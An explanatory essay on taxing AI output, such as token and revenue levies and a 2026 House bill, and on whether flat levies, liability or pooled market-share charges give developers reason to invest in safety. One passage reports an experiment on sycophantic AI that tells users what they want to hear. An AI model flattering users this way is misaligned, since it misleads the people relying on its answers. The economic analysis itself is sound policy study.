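# Output Levies and Firms' Incentives to Invest in AI Safety

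## Taxes on AI output and the harm that firms do not pay for

An output levy is a tax or fee that a firm pays at the same rate on every unit it sells, or on every dollar of its sales. For artificial intelligence, the usual unit is the token, a fragment of text or data, often shorter than a word, that AI models take as input and produce as output. Developers already bill many customers by the token. During 2026, taxes on tokens and on AI revenue went from proposals in academic papers to bills before the US Congress. Most supporters want the money for public budgets or for people who lose their jobs to AI. Some also want an AI tax to make developers pay for the harm their products do to other people. This last aim raises the question of whether a tax on how much AI a firm sells gives the firm any reason to make its AI safer.

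### Why a developer spends too little on safety

Economists call harm from an activity an externality when it falls on outsiders who are not compensated. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists many possible externalities of AI, from higher water and electricity bills near data centers to lost jobs, misinformation, cyberattacks and catastrophes such as the loss of control over an AI system. For example, when a company releases a model that makes hacking easier, the victims bear most of the losses, and other institutions pay to strengthen their defenses. The company therefore decides whether to release the model, and to whom, without having to pay most of these costs.

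Suppose a developer's model carries out 100 million tasks a year, and one task in a million leads to a break-in that costs an outsider $500,000. The expected damage is $50 million a year, or 50 cents a task. A monitoring system that costs $10 million a year would reduce the damage to $20 million. Society as a whole would benefit, since $10 million of spending would prevent $30 million of harm. But if the developer bears only a tenth of the damage, through lost customers and occasional lawsuits, it would save only $3 million by spending $10 million, so it has no financial reason to buy the system. In general, a firm that bears a share *s* of the harm gains from a safety measure only when *s* times the reduction in harm exceeds the measure's cost. In this example, *s* would have to be above one third.

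Firms usually bear some of the harm their AI causes, because customers leave a product that hurts them and a bad enough accident can ruin a company's reputation. The gap between the harm a firm causes and the harm it bears is widest when the victims are not customers, when nobody can trace the harm to a particular model, or when the loss exceeds everything the company owns.

The $50 million is the number of tasks multiplied by the expected damage from each, and the developer controls both. Economists who study accidents call the number of tasks the activity level. They use care, or precaution, for what a firm does to reduce the expected damage per task, which includes a developer's safety investment. A motorist likewise chooses how many miles to drive and how carefully to drive them. The distinction matters because a policy can change one choice without changing the other. Halving the number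 of tasks would cut the damage to $25 million, but 50 million tasks that people wanted would not be done. The monitoring system reduces the damage further without eliminating any tasks. Even with the system, each task causes 20 cents of expected damage to somebody else, so a task that a user values at only a few cents more than it costs to run is not worth doing. A policy that dealt fully with the harm would have to influence both decisions.

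### Two standard remedies

The economist Arthur Pigou proposed the corrective tax in 1920, using examples such as factory smoke to argue that prices can omit part of what an activity costs society. The tax adds the missing part to the price, and ideally its rate equals the damage done by one more unit of the activity. Faivre and Cen use a tax on AI's electricity use to describe three ways a firm may react. The developer may design models that give shorter answers, switch to more efficient algorithms, or raise its prices, which leads customers to use less. All three reduce electricity use, because the tax falls directly on it. Problems arise when the tax falls on a stand-in for the harm. Faivre and Cen report warnings in the literature that a corrective tax fails when the state cannot estimate the social cost, or cannot adjust the tax for everything that changes the expected harm. In the example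 above, the right charge is 50 cents a task for a developer without monitoring and 20 cents for a developer with it, but an official who only counts tasks cannot tell the two developers apart.

Strict liability pursues the same goal through the courts by making whoever causes a harm pay for it, even if they were careful. The developer in the example would owe $500,000 for every break-in, or about $50 million a year without the monitoring system and $20 million with it, so buying the system would be cheaper than going without it. The developer would have to recover the remaining $20 million from its customers by charging 20 cents more per task, which would discourage uses that are not worth their risk. Under negligence, the more familiar rule, a defendant who took reasonable care owes nothing. If a court regarded the monitoring system as reasonable care, the developer would install it and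 pay for none of the remaining break-ins, so the price of its AI would be 20 cents per task too low. In theory, strict liability leads the developer to buy the system and customers to use the AI only when it is worth the risk. In practice, it works only if the victim can show which model did the damage and the defendant can afford the judgment, and these conditions are most doubtful for the largest harms. That is one reason to consider charges that a government collects in advance.

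### The levies under discussion

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) groups its proposals by what they would tax: data centers, chips, data, AI companies and their products, automation, and the economy at large. The token tax and the AI revenue tax are both among them. Their stated aims include raising revenue, covering the costs that data centers impose on their neighbors, discouraging layoffs and speculative investment, and checking concentrated power. Judging by their titles, none of the 34 is a charge on a model's accidents or on the risk it poses.

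Much of the economic theory of the token tax comes from Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. Governments rely largely on taxes on wages. If AI takes over most work, that revenue will disappear, and Korinek and Lockwood conclude that taxes on consumption should replace it. A token tax is a consumption tax if it applies only to people's personal use of AI. Businesses that use AI to make something else would be exempt, much as they are under a value-added tax, because a tax on the tools of production distorts how firms produce. The paper is about revenue, and a footnote sets aside the use of taxes to make developers bear AI's social harms and existential risks.

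Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, turn the idea into something closer to an administrative scheme. They borrow Korinek and Lockwood's formula for the most that a tax on labor can raise as a share of GDP,

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)},$$

where α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital and ε measures how strongly the taxable labor base responds to the tax. With ε at 0.5, the ceiling is about 46% of GDP when capital takes 40% of income, and under 10% when capital takes 90%. To help fill the hole, Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage surcharge on the bill for running a model: at a rate of 10%, a dollar's worth of tokens would carry ten cents of tax. They too would tax only final use, so that a chatbot one business sells to another would escape. The country where the customer uses the AI would collect the money, which matters to the many countries that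 host no leading developer.

Most of the technical work by Irwin and colleagues is about making sure tokens are counted honestly. Cloud companies, which run the models, would first try to verify a developer's token count from outside the system. If that failed, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the system from within. These steps measure only quantity, and Irwin and colleagues do not claim otherwise. An auditor could complete all of them without learning whether the tokens helped a pupil with algebra or a criminal with a break-in. Irwin and colleagues want to reduce the risks of fiscal crises, falling living standards, citizens losing influence over their governments, and inequality between countries. They contrast these with the dangers of AI capabilities, which most safety researchers have focused on.

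Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has floated a 3% federal tax on revenue from model usage, which the government would then redistribute, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs* (Huamani, 2026) describes a June 2026 essay in which he named taxes on "relevant companies" as one way to finance a basic income if AI permanently lowers the demand for labor. For safety, the same essay proposed regulation rather than a tax, with technical tests and audits as rigorous as those for aircraft and no release for models that fall short.

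The most concrete proposal is H.R. 10044, the U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representative Greg Casar of Texas and two fellow Democrats introduced on August 6, 2026. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* page, a bill tracker's summary, companies that develop, modify or sell access to certain large models would calculate the tax in two ways each year and pay the larger amount. The first is 2% of the market value of the tokens they process. The second is 3% of what they receive for AI services, plus certain dealings with related companies. These rates would apply when unemployment is at or below 5% on a measure called U-4, which counts people who have given up looking for work along with the unemployed. Both rates would rise when unemployment is above that level. The tax would begin one year after enactment, and some research and nonprofit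 uses would be exempt.

At the starting rates, a company whose tokens are worth exactly what it earns from them always owes more under the revenue calculation. On $1 billion of sales, it would owe $30 million, compared with $20 million under the token calculation. The token calculation gives the larger tax only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, which might happen at a company that gives much of its AI away. In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* post, Casar said the double test stops companies from escaping the tax by redefining the token. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) had raised this problem in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, since each developer defines its own token and the same prompt yields different counts in different models.

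All the money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would pay for jobs in fields such as housing, infrastructure and child care. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, adds a second purpose, which is to offset the tax advantage companies now gain by automating jobs. It also describes a special rule for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that deploys one would pay the tax if it uses the model to cut its workforce costs. The bill went to the House committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means. A fourth sponsor joined on August 20, and PolicyRisk lists the bill as introduced, with no roll-call vote.

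### When the tax doubles as a safety measure

Nobody in this group proposes the levy as a way to prevent accidents, so it would be unfair to fault their proposals for not preventing them. A tax meant to fund a jobs program succeeds if it raises the money. Raising revenue can even conflict with reducing harm, because a treasury wants a stable tax base and a corrective tax shrinks its own base when it works. Korinek and Lockwood note that taxes on externalities can raise only limited revenue.

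The two purposes are easily confused, however. Wamhoff and colleagues discuss the token tax under AI's negative externalities, although they mainly mean lost jobs and environmental damage. Faivre and Cen include cyberattacks and catastrophic risk among the externalities that an AI tax might address. They also see a practical advantage in a tax, because the US Senate can pass major tax legislation by a simple majority, while most safety regulation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. People who have given up on regulation may well turn to a tax for this reason. But under H.R. 10044, two developers with $1 billion of sales each would both owe $30 million, regardless of what they had spent on safety, and the next section proves that a flat rate of this kind does not change the incentive to take care.

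Adjusting a tax rate does not help if the rate is tied to the wrong measure. *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* (Choi and Connell, 2026) argues that any fixed AI tax is fragile because economists do not know whether AI will, on balance, replace workers or make them more productive. It proposes taxing automation when real wages fall and subsidizing it when they rise. This is a corrective tax in the proper sense, but it targets wages. The rates in H.R. 10044 similarly follow unemployment, so developers cannot lower either charge by preventing break-ins.

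A flat tax could still improve safety through its revenue. Faivre and Cen would spend some of it on inspectors, auditors and incident reporting, and the sums need not be large. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models. A 3% levy would collect three times that much from a single developer with $1 billion of sales. But the safety gain would then come from how the money is spent, and a tax on anything else could fund the same work equally well.

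### The case against taxing AI use

Critics object to these levies even as sources of revenue. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes the fullest case in *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation*. It argues that a token tax raises the price of a productive tool, and that the firms that use it most pay most. Large companies can absorb the cost, but small ones, which often have the most to gain from AI, may go without it. ITIF also doubts that there is a fiscal emergency. In its model, labor's share of income would have to drop from 57% to 52% in one year before tax revenue fell below the previous year's level, and to about 21% over a decade for the tax base to keep weakening. Michel's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* (2026) argues that taxing AI would hurt the workers it is supposed to help, and Bloomberg's *Taxing Artificial Intelligence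 Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026) likens taxes meant to slow job losses to holding back the tide.

Korinek and Lockwood's exemption for business use partly addresses this objection. H.R. 10044 seems more vulnerable to it, and Casar's interviewer asked him why he would tax a business input when a higher corporate tax would distort less. He replied that AI sales would grow along with the unemployment they cause, while corporate profits might not.

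If each use of AI carries some risk to outsiders, a corrective tax aimed at safety is partly meant to raise the price. But a flat levy raises prices equally for a harmless translation and a dangerous task, and for careful and careless developers' models. The exemption for business use would match the tax to the risk even less well, because it would leave untaxed the AI agents that companies run inside their own computer systems, where a failure could do a great deal of damage.

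### What a charge can follow

A levy has to be based on something an official can observe, and there are broadly three candidates. Output is the easiest to observe because developers already meter it for billing. An experience-rated levy is instead based on a firm's record, rising after its products cause harm and falling after years with little harm. In the invented example, a developer with 40 break-ins a year would pay less than a rival of the same size with 100, and the monitoring system would start to earn back its cost. Such a levy depends on harms that are frequent enough to count and traceable to their source, and a catastrophe that has not yet happened does not appear in any firm's record.

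For harms of that kind, the charge would have to be based on predicted risk, an estimate of the damage a firm's models may do, made before any occurs. If the estimate is reasonably accurate, such a charge could reward the developer as soon as it switches on the monitoring system. Faivre and Cen warn that estimates of catastrophic risk are inherently speculative. They also mention a modest step in this direction, which is to keep the output levy but give a tax credit to firms that meet safety benchmarks. They caution that such credits are harder to define and enforce, and that firms may learn to game them.

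## Why a flat tax per unit does not reward the safer firm

Suppose the government taxes the developer in the break-in example 50 cents a task, equal to the expected damage, so the developer owes $50 million a year. If it buys the $10 million monitoring system, the damage falls to $20 million, but the developer still carries out as many tasks and owes the same tax. It therefore has no financial reason to prevent break-ins.

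Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, proved the general result in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2011), which compares taxes with lawsuits as ways to control harm to outsiders. His 2010 working paper gives the full model.

### A firm that chooses both output and care

In the model a firm picks two things: *x*, the number of units it produces, and *e*, what it spends on precautions per unit. Its benefit from producing, before precautions and taxes, is *b*(*x*). Each unit does expected harm *y*(*e*) to other people. More precaution means less harm, though each extra dollar prevents less than the one before. Society's gain is the firm's benefit minus the harm and the cost of precautions:

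$$b(x) - (y(e) + e)\,x.$$

The best *e* is the point where the last dollar of precaution prevents exactly one dollar of harm. Suppose the harm per unit is *y*(*e*) = 4/(1 + *e*). A firm that spends nothing on precaution then does $4 of harm per unit. Spending $1 per unit halves the harm to $2, for a combined cost of $3. Spending $2 cuts the harm to $1.33 but raises the combined cost to $3.33. The best *e* is therefore 1.

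Now let the government charge a tax *t* on each unit. The firm maximizes

$$b(x) - (t + e)\,x.$$

The expression no longer includes harm, and *e* appears only as a cost, so the firm does best with *e* = 0 whatever the tax rate. A tax of 40 would reduce production more than a tax of 4, but the firm would still take no precautions. The most the government can do with this tax is set *t* at 4, the harm per unit from a careless firm. The firm then produces the right amount of the product given its danger, but the product is still more dangerous than it should be.

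This argument assumes that *t* cannot vary with *e*. Shavell gives two reasons for the assumption. The state may find precautions costly to verify, and the firm may choose them after the state has set the tax. His examples come from oil tankers, where an owner can train the crew, fit sonar or hire a pilot boat to escort the ship into port. An AI developer's precautions seem at least as hard to measure. Irwin and colleagues want token tax rates to differ between families of models, but the differences would depend on the language and the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. They expect the tax to push developers toward more efficient tokenizers, which fits the theory's prediction that firms economize on whatever is taxed. A levy on every token processed could even make some precautions more expensive, such as using a second model to review what the first one is about to do.

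### What liability adds

Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm if somebody sues, which happens with probability *p*. The firm now minimizes *p* × *y*(*e*) + *e*, so precaution reduces the damages it expects to pay. If *p* is 9/16, the firm minimizes 2.25/(1 + *e*) + *e* by choosing *e* = 0.5. This is half the ideal amount, because the firm saves an average of only about 56 cents in damages for each dollar of harm it prevents.

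It also produces too much. Each unit costs the firm 1.50 in expected damages and 0.50 in precautions, or 2 in total. Society's cost is 3.17, since the harm per unit is 2.67. Shavell's remedy is to use both instruments. Firms that lose in court pay for the whole harm, and the tax covers only the harm that escapes suit:

$$t = (1-p)\,y(e) = \tfrac{7}{16} \times 2.67 \approx 1.17.$$

The tax reduces production to the right level for a product that dangerous. The firm's precaution stays at 0.5, because liability is its only incentive to take any.

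Suppose the firm gets a benefit of about 10 from its first unit and steadily less from each further unit, reaching zero at the tenth.

| Rule | Precaution per unit | Harm per unit | Units | Total harm | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax, no liability | 0 | 4 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Tax of 4 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 24 | 18 |
| Liability, *p* = 9/16 | 0.5 | 2.67 | 8 | 21.3 | 22.7 |
| Liability plus tax of 1.17 | 0.5 | 2.67 | 6.8 | 18.2 | 23.3 |
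| Ideal | 1 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 24.5 |

The flat tax removes 16 of the 40 units of harm here, but only by reducing the firm's output. Liability removes more harm and leaves buyers two more units of output than the tax does.

Shavell proves that liability beats the tax only when *p* is above a threshold, about 0.34 in this example. If victims recover a quarter of the harm or less, the firm takes no precautions under liability either, and it produces far too much. Anyone who thinks that most AI harm will never lead to a successful lawsuit therefore has a reasonable argument for a tax as a way to limit how much AI people use, but the tax still gives the firm no reason to take precautions.

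Courts could in principle make up for the missing lawsuits by multiplying damages. In the example, charging 16/9 of the harm would restore the ideal precaution. Shavell objects that the multiplied sum may exceed what the firm owns. A tax has an advantage here because the firm pays for expected harm as it goes along, which it can often afford even when it could not pay for an actual disaster.

### Firms that differ in danger

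So far every firm has had the same technology. Another version of Shavell's model leaves out precautions and assumes that some firms are more dangerous than others, but the state cannot tell which. The best flat tax then equals the average harm per unit, and every firm produces the same amount.

Suppose two developers have the benefits used in the table, but one does 1 of harm per unit and the other does 7. With a tax of 4 per unit, both produce 6 units, though ideally the safer developer would produce 9 and the more dangerous one 3. The tax overcharges the safer developer by 3 per unit and undercharges the other by 3. A flat levy can therefore not only fail to reward safety but also hold back the firm whose product people should use more.

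Under liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes, so no one has to estimate that harm beforehand. If a tanker spills its oil, the state has to measure the spill but doesn't need to know how likely it was. In this example, liability works better than the tax when *p* is above 0.4. Shavell's companion paper, *The Corrective Tax versus Liability*, argues that considerations like these help explain why governments mostly reserve corrective taxes for pollution and leave other accidents to the courts. It adds that liability is cheaper to run, since the courts get involved only when harm occurs.

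### What happens to market share

A company's managers might want to spend on safety anyway, out of conviction, but competition makes that expensive. Suppose two developers sell interchangeable AI services, and the market price is 100 minus the total number of units they sell. Each unit costs 10 to produce and is taxed at 12. Each firm decides how much to sell, taking the other's sales as given, which economists call Cournot competition. A firm with unit cost *c*, including the tax, facing a rival with unit cost *d*, will sell (100 − 2*c* + *d*)/3 units, and its profit is the square of that number.

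If neither firm spends anything on safety, each has a cost of 22 per unit, sells 26 units and earns 676. If only one spends 3 per unit on safety, its sales drop to 24 and its profit to 576, while its rival sells 27 units and earns 729. The careful firm spends 72 on safety but loses 100 in profit, because it also loses sales to its rival. If both spend 3 per unit, each sells 25 units and earns 625.

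A firm therefore earns more by not investing, whatever its rival does. It earns 676 rather than 576 if the rival does not invest, and 729 rather than 625 if the rival does. So neither firm invests. This is worse than the familiar problem in which firms would all be willing to invest if the others did too. Here each firm earns less when both invest (625) than when neither does (676), so they would not agree to invest even if the agreement could be enforced. The spending would benefit outsiders, who are not party to any such agreement.

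The tax of 12 does not affect whether a firm invests in safety. Without the tax, a firm's profit would still fall from 900 to 784 if it invested alone. That loss is slightly larger than the loss under the tax, but only because the untaxed firm has more units to make safe.

### How much an output tax misses

*A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry* (Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf, 2001) estimates the size of this problem in environmental policy. In the paper, a tax on pollution raises the price of the dirty product, so people buy less of it, and also gives factories a reason to add scrubbers or switch to cleaner fuel. A tax on the product only reduces sales.

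Many real taxes have this defect. A gasoline tax encourages people to drive less but gives them no reason to fit pollution controls. In 1992 the United States taxed the kinds of chemicals found at contaminated Superfund sites at between $0.22 and $4.87 a ton, and a company that avoided spills paid the same rate as one that did not. Some European charges on industrial wastewater were based on an assumed industry-wide rate of pollution per unit of output, so a factory could not lower its bill by polluting less per unit.

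Fullerton and colleagues model an economy of identical households who choose among leisure, a clean good and a dirty good. Producers make the dirty good from labor and emissions, and can partly substitute one for the other. Markets are perfectly competitive, everyone has complete information, and a 40% tax on wages already exists. A dollar's worth of emissions does 30 cents of damage. Under these assumptions, introducing a small output tax benefits society less than half as much as introducing a small emissions tax.

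The exact fraction should not be applied to AI. It concerns a small tax and depends heavily on how easily producers can swap emissions for labor, on which there is little evidence by the paper's own account. The more useful finding is that the loss from taxing output instead of emissions grows substantially as that swap becomes easier, while how easily consumers switch between products matters much less. For AI, the corresponding factor is how much a developer can reduce the harm per task by spending money. An output levy misses a large gain if a monitoring system that costs 10 cents a task can prevent 30 cents of harm, but very little if nothing a developer does makes much difference.

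The comparison also leaves out the cost of measuring emissions, which is usually why governments tax output instead. An output tax requires officials to estimate pollution per unit once and then count units. For that case, Fullerton and colleagues suggest setting the output tax so that it raises the product's price by as much as the ideal pollution tax would have. In their base case, the ideal tax on emissions is 24% and emissions make up half of output, so the output tax should be 12%, and it should not be set lower just because it is less precise than a tax on emissions.

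Sweden combines a flat rate with a charge on measured emissions. Large heat and power plants with measuring equipment pay for the nitrogen oxides they emit. Plants without it pay as if they emitted a standard amount, which is set above typical emissions to give them a reason to install meters. The state then returns the money in proportion to the energy each plant produces, so plants that emit relatively little per unit of energy gain money overall at the expense of those that emit more.

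### Fees and fines in the AI supply chain

The two-firm example treated safety as a cost per unit, but much AI safety work happens once, before release, and its cost does not depend on how many people use the model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) studies this kind of investment. One provider offers a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer service chatbot. When the chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice, the agency pays a penalty or its reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such accidents by paying for more safety training. The provider bears no accident costs, but it can charge more for a safer model.

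Tsoy finds that the provider invests less in safety when it charges by the token than when it sells subscriptions. A per-token fee makes each extra customer more expensive for an agency to serve, so the agency loses sales to its rivals, as the careful firm did above. When two agencies sell nearly identical services, each dollar of per-token fees costs an agency about $1.33 in profit, compared with $1 for each dollar of subscription fees. The agency will therefore pay less in total for a safer model when charged by the token, and the provider recovers less of the value of safety.

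These fees are private prices, and it would be a mistake to read the result as a finding about token taxes. The fee goes to the company that decides how much to invest, whereas a tax goes to the treasury. A different part of the model is more relevant. An agency aims for a level of safety training given by

$$k = \left(\frac{\beta\, b\, A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)},$$

where *b* is the accident cost that training can remove, λ is the price of training data, β measures how quickly training reduces accidents, and *A* is the profit the agency loses when its unit cost goes up. (If the provider has already supplied more than *k*, the agency adds nothing.) *A* is proportional to the agency's sales, because a firm with more customers gains more from making each interaction cheaper.

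Tsoy does not analyze an output levy, but a flat tax would enter the model as a unit cost that training cannot reduce. It would lower sales, and therefore *A* and *k*. If β is 1, a tax that cut sales by a fifth would cut the safety target by about 11%. A flat levy may therefore slightly weaken any existing incentive to invest in safety, because firms would have fewer sales over which to spread the cost of that investment.

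Fines for accidents have the opposite effect because they raise *b*. Doubling *b*, again with β at 1, would raise the target by about 41%. Tsoy concludes that higher fines increase investment but reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. In an extension where the provider is also liable, investment rises with the liability that training can reduce and falls with the liability that remains however well the provider trains the model, which is the only kind an output levy imposes.

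This result comes from a theoretical model that covers everyday errors, such as toxic replies and bad advice, but not catastrophic risks. In the model, the competing firms are all alike, and AI gives none of them enough of an advantage to drive out the others.

### Could something else supply the incentive?

The strongest reason to think firms would still spend on safety under a flat tax is that customers may pay for it. In an experiment reported in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), people who used a personalized AI service bid more than theory predicted for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) studied sycophantic AI, which tells users what they would like to hear. Participants rated a more sycophantic version slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it for a future task. The differences were tiny, but they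 favored the better-behaved version.

The privacy label promised complete protection, which no real certificate can promise. Both experiments also concern harm to the customer, and a person buying an AI agent has much less reason to pay extra for one that will not help someone break into a stranger's computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this point about harms to third parties in general, citing AI-made intimate images of people who did not consent. It adds that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

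Even where customers will pay more for safety, the flat tax adds nothing to a firm's incentive to invest in it. In the two-firm example, spending 3 per unit on safety is profitable if customers will pay more than 3 extra, with or without the tax of 12. A levy on revenue slightly weakens the incentive because it takes a share of the extra payment. At a rate of 3%, customers would have to pay more than about 3.09 extra for the spending to be profitable.

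The levy's revenue could also fund safety work, including shared evaluation tools that, as Faivre and Cen point out, no single company will fully pay for. Fees on tobacco companies already help fund the Food and Drug Administration's regulation of tobacco. Better tools would make safety cheaper, but under a flat tax alone, a firm would still adopt only those precautions that cost it nothing or that customers will pay for.

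Subsidies would go further. If both firms in the example invested and the government refunded the 3 per unit, the refund would cost 156 out of tax receipts of 624. A slightly larger refund would make investing profitable. Tsoy also suggests that higher taxes on the industry could help pay for a subsidy to the provider. But the government would have to check that a firm did the safety work, and the reason for a flat tax was that it couldn't. If it could verify precautions well enough to subsidize them, it could instead charge careful firms a lower rate.

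A flat tax is the right choice in some cases. Shavell expects taxes to do better than liability for pollution of air and large bodies of water, where a given amount of a pollutant does much the same harm whoever releases it and victims can rarely prove the source. Carbon dioxide is close to ideal for a flat tax, because burning a fuel releases the carbon in it and, as Fullerton and colleagues note, removing that carbon from the exhaust was prohibitively expensive when they wrote. In the example of two developers, the tax also compares better with liability when their harms are closer together. If they do 3 and 5 of harm per unit, instead of 1 and 7, liability beats the tax only when victims recover more than about 76% of the harm.

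Some costs of AI may be proportional to output, such as the strain that computing puts on a local power grid, although a tax on electricity would track that better than a tax on tokens. Harm from accidents and misuse is not proportional to output, because the harm from a thousand tokens depends on what the model can do, who is using it and which safeguards are running. The developer controls much of this.

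### A license to do harm

Other critics would object that even a perfectly targeted tax lets firms buy permission to hurt people. Faivre and Cen report the worry that a company will treat the tax as a cost of doing business, or even as a moral license, and carry on as before. They consider this most serious where money cannot undo the damage, and give unsafe AI development as one example. They think putting a price on violations of rights, such as discrimination, may be wrong in principle because it implies that some amount of the violation is acceptable.

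They reply that a tax is often meant to price an activity without banning it. A ban may be too strong for something that also does a lot of good, and a government can tax some harms and prohibit others. They add that the objection does not apply to a tax meant to raise money.

A good defense of a tax based on harm is that a firm that pays it and carries on still looks for ways to do less damage, since each reduction lowers its bill. This defense does not work for an output levy, which charges careful and careless firms the same amount per unit and gives neither anything back for doing less harm.

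The levy would do the most damage if courts treated it as a legal license to cause harm. Companies that pay an AI levy could plausibly argue that they have already paid for the harm and that courts should reduce the damages they owe. Under Shavell's joint rule, liability should stay at 100% of the harm, and the tax should cover only what lawsuits miss. If lawmakers instead halved damages in the first example and raised the tax to make up the difference, the tax would rise from 1.17 to about 2.71 per unit, and the firm would cut its spending on precautions from 0.50 to about 0.06.

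## When the industry's harm is shared by market share

A flat tax does not reward safety because the bill never depends on the harm. A government could instead charge developers the exact total of the harm that AI did that year. If it cannot tell whose model caused which harm, an obvious way to divide the bill is by market share. Under this pooled levy, a developer with 20% of sales pays for 20% of the harm. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests several existing schemes as templates for handling AI injuries whose cause is uncertain, including the US law that makes polluters share the cost of cleaning up toxic sites, the tax on each vaccine dose, and the common fund that nuclear operators pay into.

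Under a pooled levy, the industry pays less when its products do less harm, but the developer that pays for the improvement receives only part of the saving.

### Each firm counts only its own share

Suppose five developers each have a fifth of the market, and one of them could spend $1 million on a safeguard that reduces the industry's harm by $4 million. Its bill would fall by a fifth of that, or $800,000, so it would lose $200,000 by buying the safeguard. Its four rivals would save the other $3.2 million without spending anything. A developer with 40% of the market would save $1.6 million, so it would invest. The break-even share is 25%, which is the cost of the safeguard divided by the harm it prevents.

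Economists call it free-riding when firms leave a costly effort to others because they will share the benefits anyway. If all five developers bought such a safeguard, harm would fall by $20 million, and each would spend $1 million to save $4 million. But each would be $200,000 better off if it left the spending to the other four. Unlike the two competing firms under the flat tax, these five would gladly sign an enforceable agreement to invest. For the same reason, firms that share liability may start to police one another.

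Charreire and Langlais (2017), in *Imperfect competition, joint harm and market share liability*, derive the general result for two firms that jointly harm outsiders. In their model a court divides the damages, but a levy divided in the same way would give the firms the same incentives. Let *q* be one firm's output and *Q* the industry's. Let *x* be one firm's level of care, *c*(*x*) its cost, and *X* the industry's total care. The expected harm is

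$$Q^2\,h(X),$$

where *h* falls as total care rises, though each extra unit of care helps less. Because output is squared, doubling it quadruples the harm, which suits pollutants that do more damage as they build up. Care is a fixed outlay that does not depend on how much the firm sells.

For society, the last bit of care should again cost as much as the harm it prevents:

$$-h'(X)\,Q^2 = c'(x).$$

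A firm that pays by market share owes *q*/*Q* of the harm, which comes to *qQh*(*X*). It therefore stops adding care when

$$-h'(X)\,qQ = c'(x).$$

The left side is *q*/*Q* times what it was for society, so a firm with a fifth of the market counts only a fifth of the benefit of its care. This fraction would be the same if harm were proportional to output rather than to its square.

Every firm pays the same amount per unit sold, which is the industry's total harm divided by its total output. A pooled levy is therefore an output levy whose rate the government keeps resetting to the industry's average harm per unit. Taking more care lowers a firm's bill only by lowering that average, which a small firm can barely change.

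### Growth, mergers and new competitors

A firm's bill also rises when it wins customers. Suppose the industry does $100 million of harm, and a developer with 20% of the market pays $20 million. It buys a safeguard that reduces the industry's harm to $96 million, and its better reputation raises its share to 30%, so it now owes $28.8 million. Some increase makes sense, since every use of its product carries some risk. But the developer pays the industry's average rate for its new customers, even if its product is much safer than the ones they used before.

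Small firms have the weakest incentive to invest in safety. A startup with 1% of the market would save only $40,000 from the safeguard that prevents $4 million of harm, although one reckless release by a small company could do a great deal of damage. The incentive is stronger when the market is more concentrated. If two developers with 20% each merged, the combined company would buy the safeguard that neither would buy alone, and a monopolist would take all of the harm into account.

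If *n* firms split the bill equally, each pays for 1/*n* of the harm, regardless of the firm's size. Suppose five developers have market shares of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and each is considering a $1 million safeguard. If the safeguard prevents $4 million of harm, the two largest developers buy it under the market-share rule, and nobody does under equal division. If it prevents $6 million, still only the two largest buy it under the market-share rule, but all five do under equal division, since each saves $1.2 million. Neither rule is always better when firms differ in size.

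In the model of Charreire and Langlais, the firms end up the same size, so both rules give them the same fraction of the benefit of care, but the rules affect output differently. Suppose an industry has five equal firms and one more unit of output adds $10 to the harm. Under equal division, the firm that produces it pays $2 more. Under the market-share rule it pays $6 more, because its share of the whole bill also grows. Firms therefore produce less under the market-share rule, and since less output means less harm to prevent, they also spend less on care.

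The abstract of the 2017 draft reports more care under the market-share rule, but its introduction and formal proposition report less. The equations support the proposition. With two equal firms, both rules lead to the condition −*h*′(*X*)2*q*² = *c*′(*x*), and *q* is smaller under the market-share rule, so firms take less care. Charreire and Langlais (2020), in *Should environment be a concern for competition policy*, prove the same result for industries with more firms. The effect on victims is unclear, because lower output makes an accident less damaging while less care makes it more likely. It is also uncertain whether firms spend less on care than would be ideal. They take too little care at any given level of output, but if they produce far too much, they may still spend more on it than would be ideal.

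In the 2020 paper, when new firms enter the market, each firm's share of the harm shrinks under both rules. The industry's total spending on care also falls, even though more firms contribute to it. Competition policy normally encourages new firms to enter, so it can conflict with safety.

Charreire and Langlais's remedy is to multiply the damages by the number of firms, so that each firm counts the full benefit of its care. When damages are divided equally, this raises the charge for an extra unit in the five-firm example from $2 to $10, which equals the harm the unit does. New firms then increase both output and care, and with enough of them the industry approaches the ideal. Under the market-share rule, the same correction raises the charge from $6 to $30. With ten firms and the same total output and care, it would be $55. As more firms enter, the industry shrinks toward nothing, so a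 limited number of firms is best for society. Lawmakers who divided an AI levy by market share and then scaled it up to stop free-riding could therefore suppress useful AI.

### Harm that nobody can trace

These problems arise because the government cannot tell how much harm each firm does. If it knew, it could charge each firm for its own harm, and every firm would count the full benefit of its care without any multiplier. Charreire and Langlais point out that dividing the bill by plain market share weakens the incentive to take care even when the harm is separable. A government that can trace harm to individual firms should therefore not divide the bill by market share just because sales are easier to measure.

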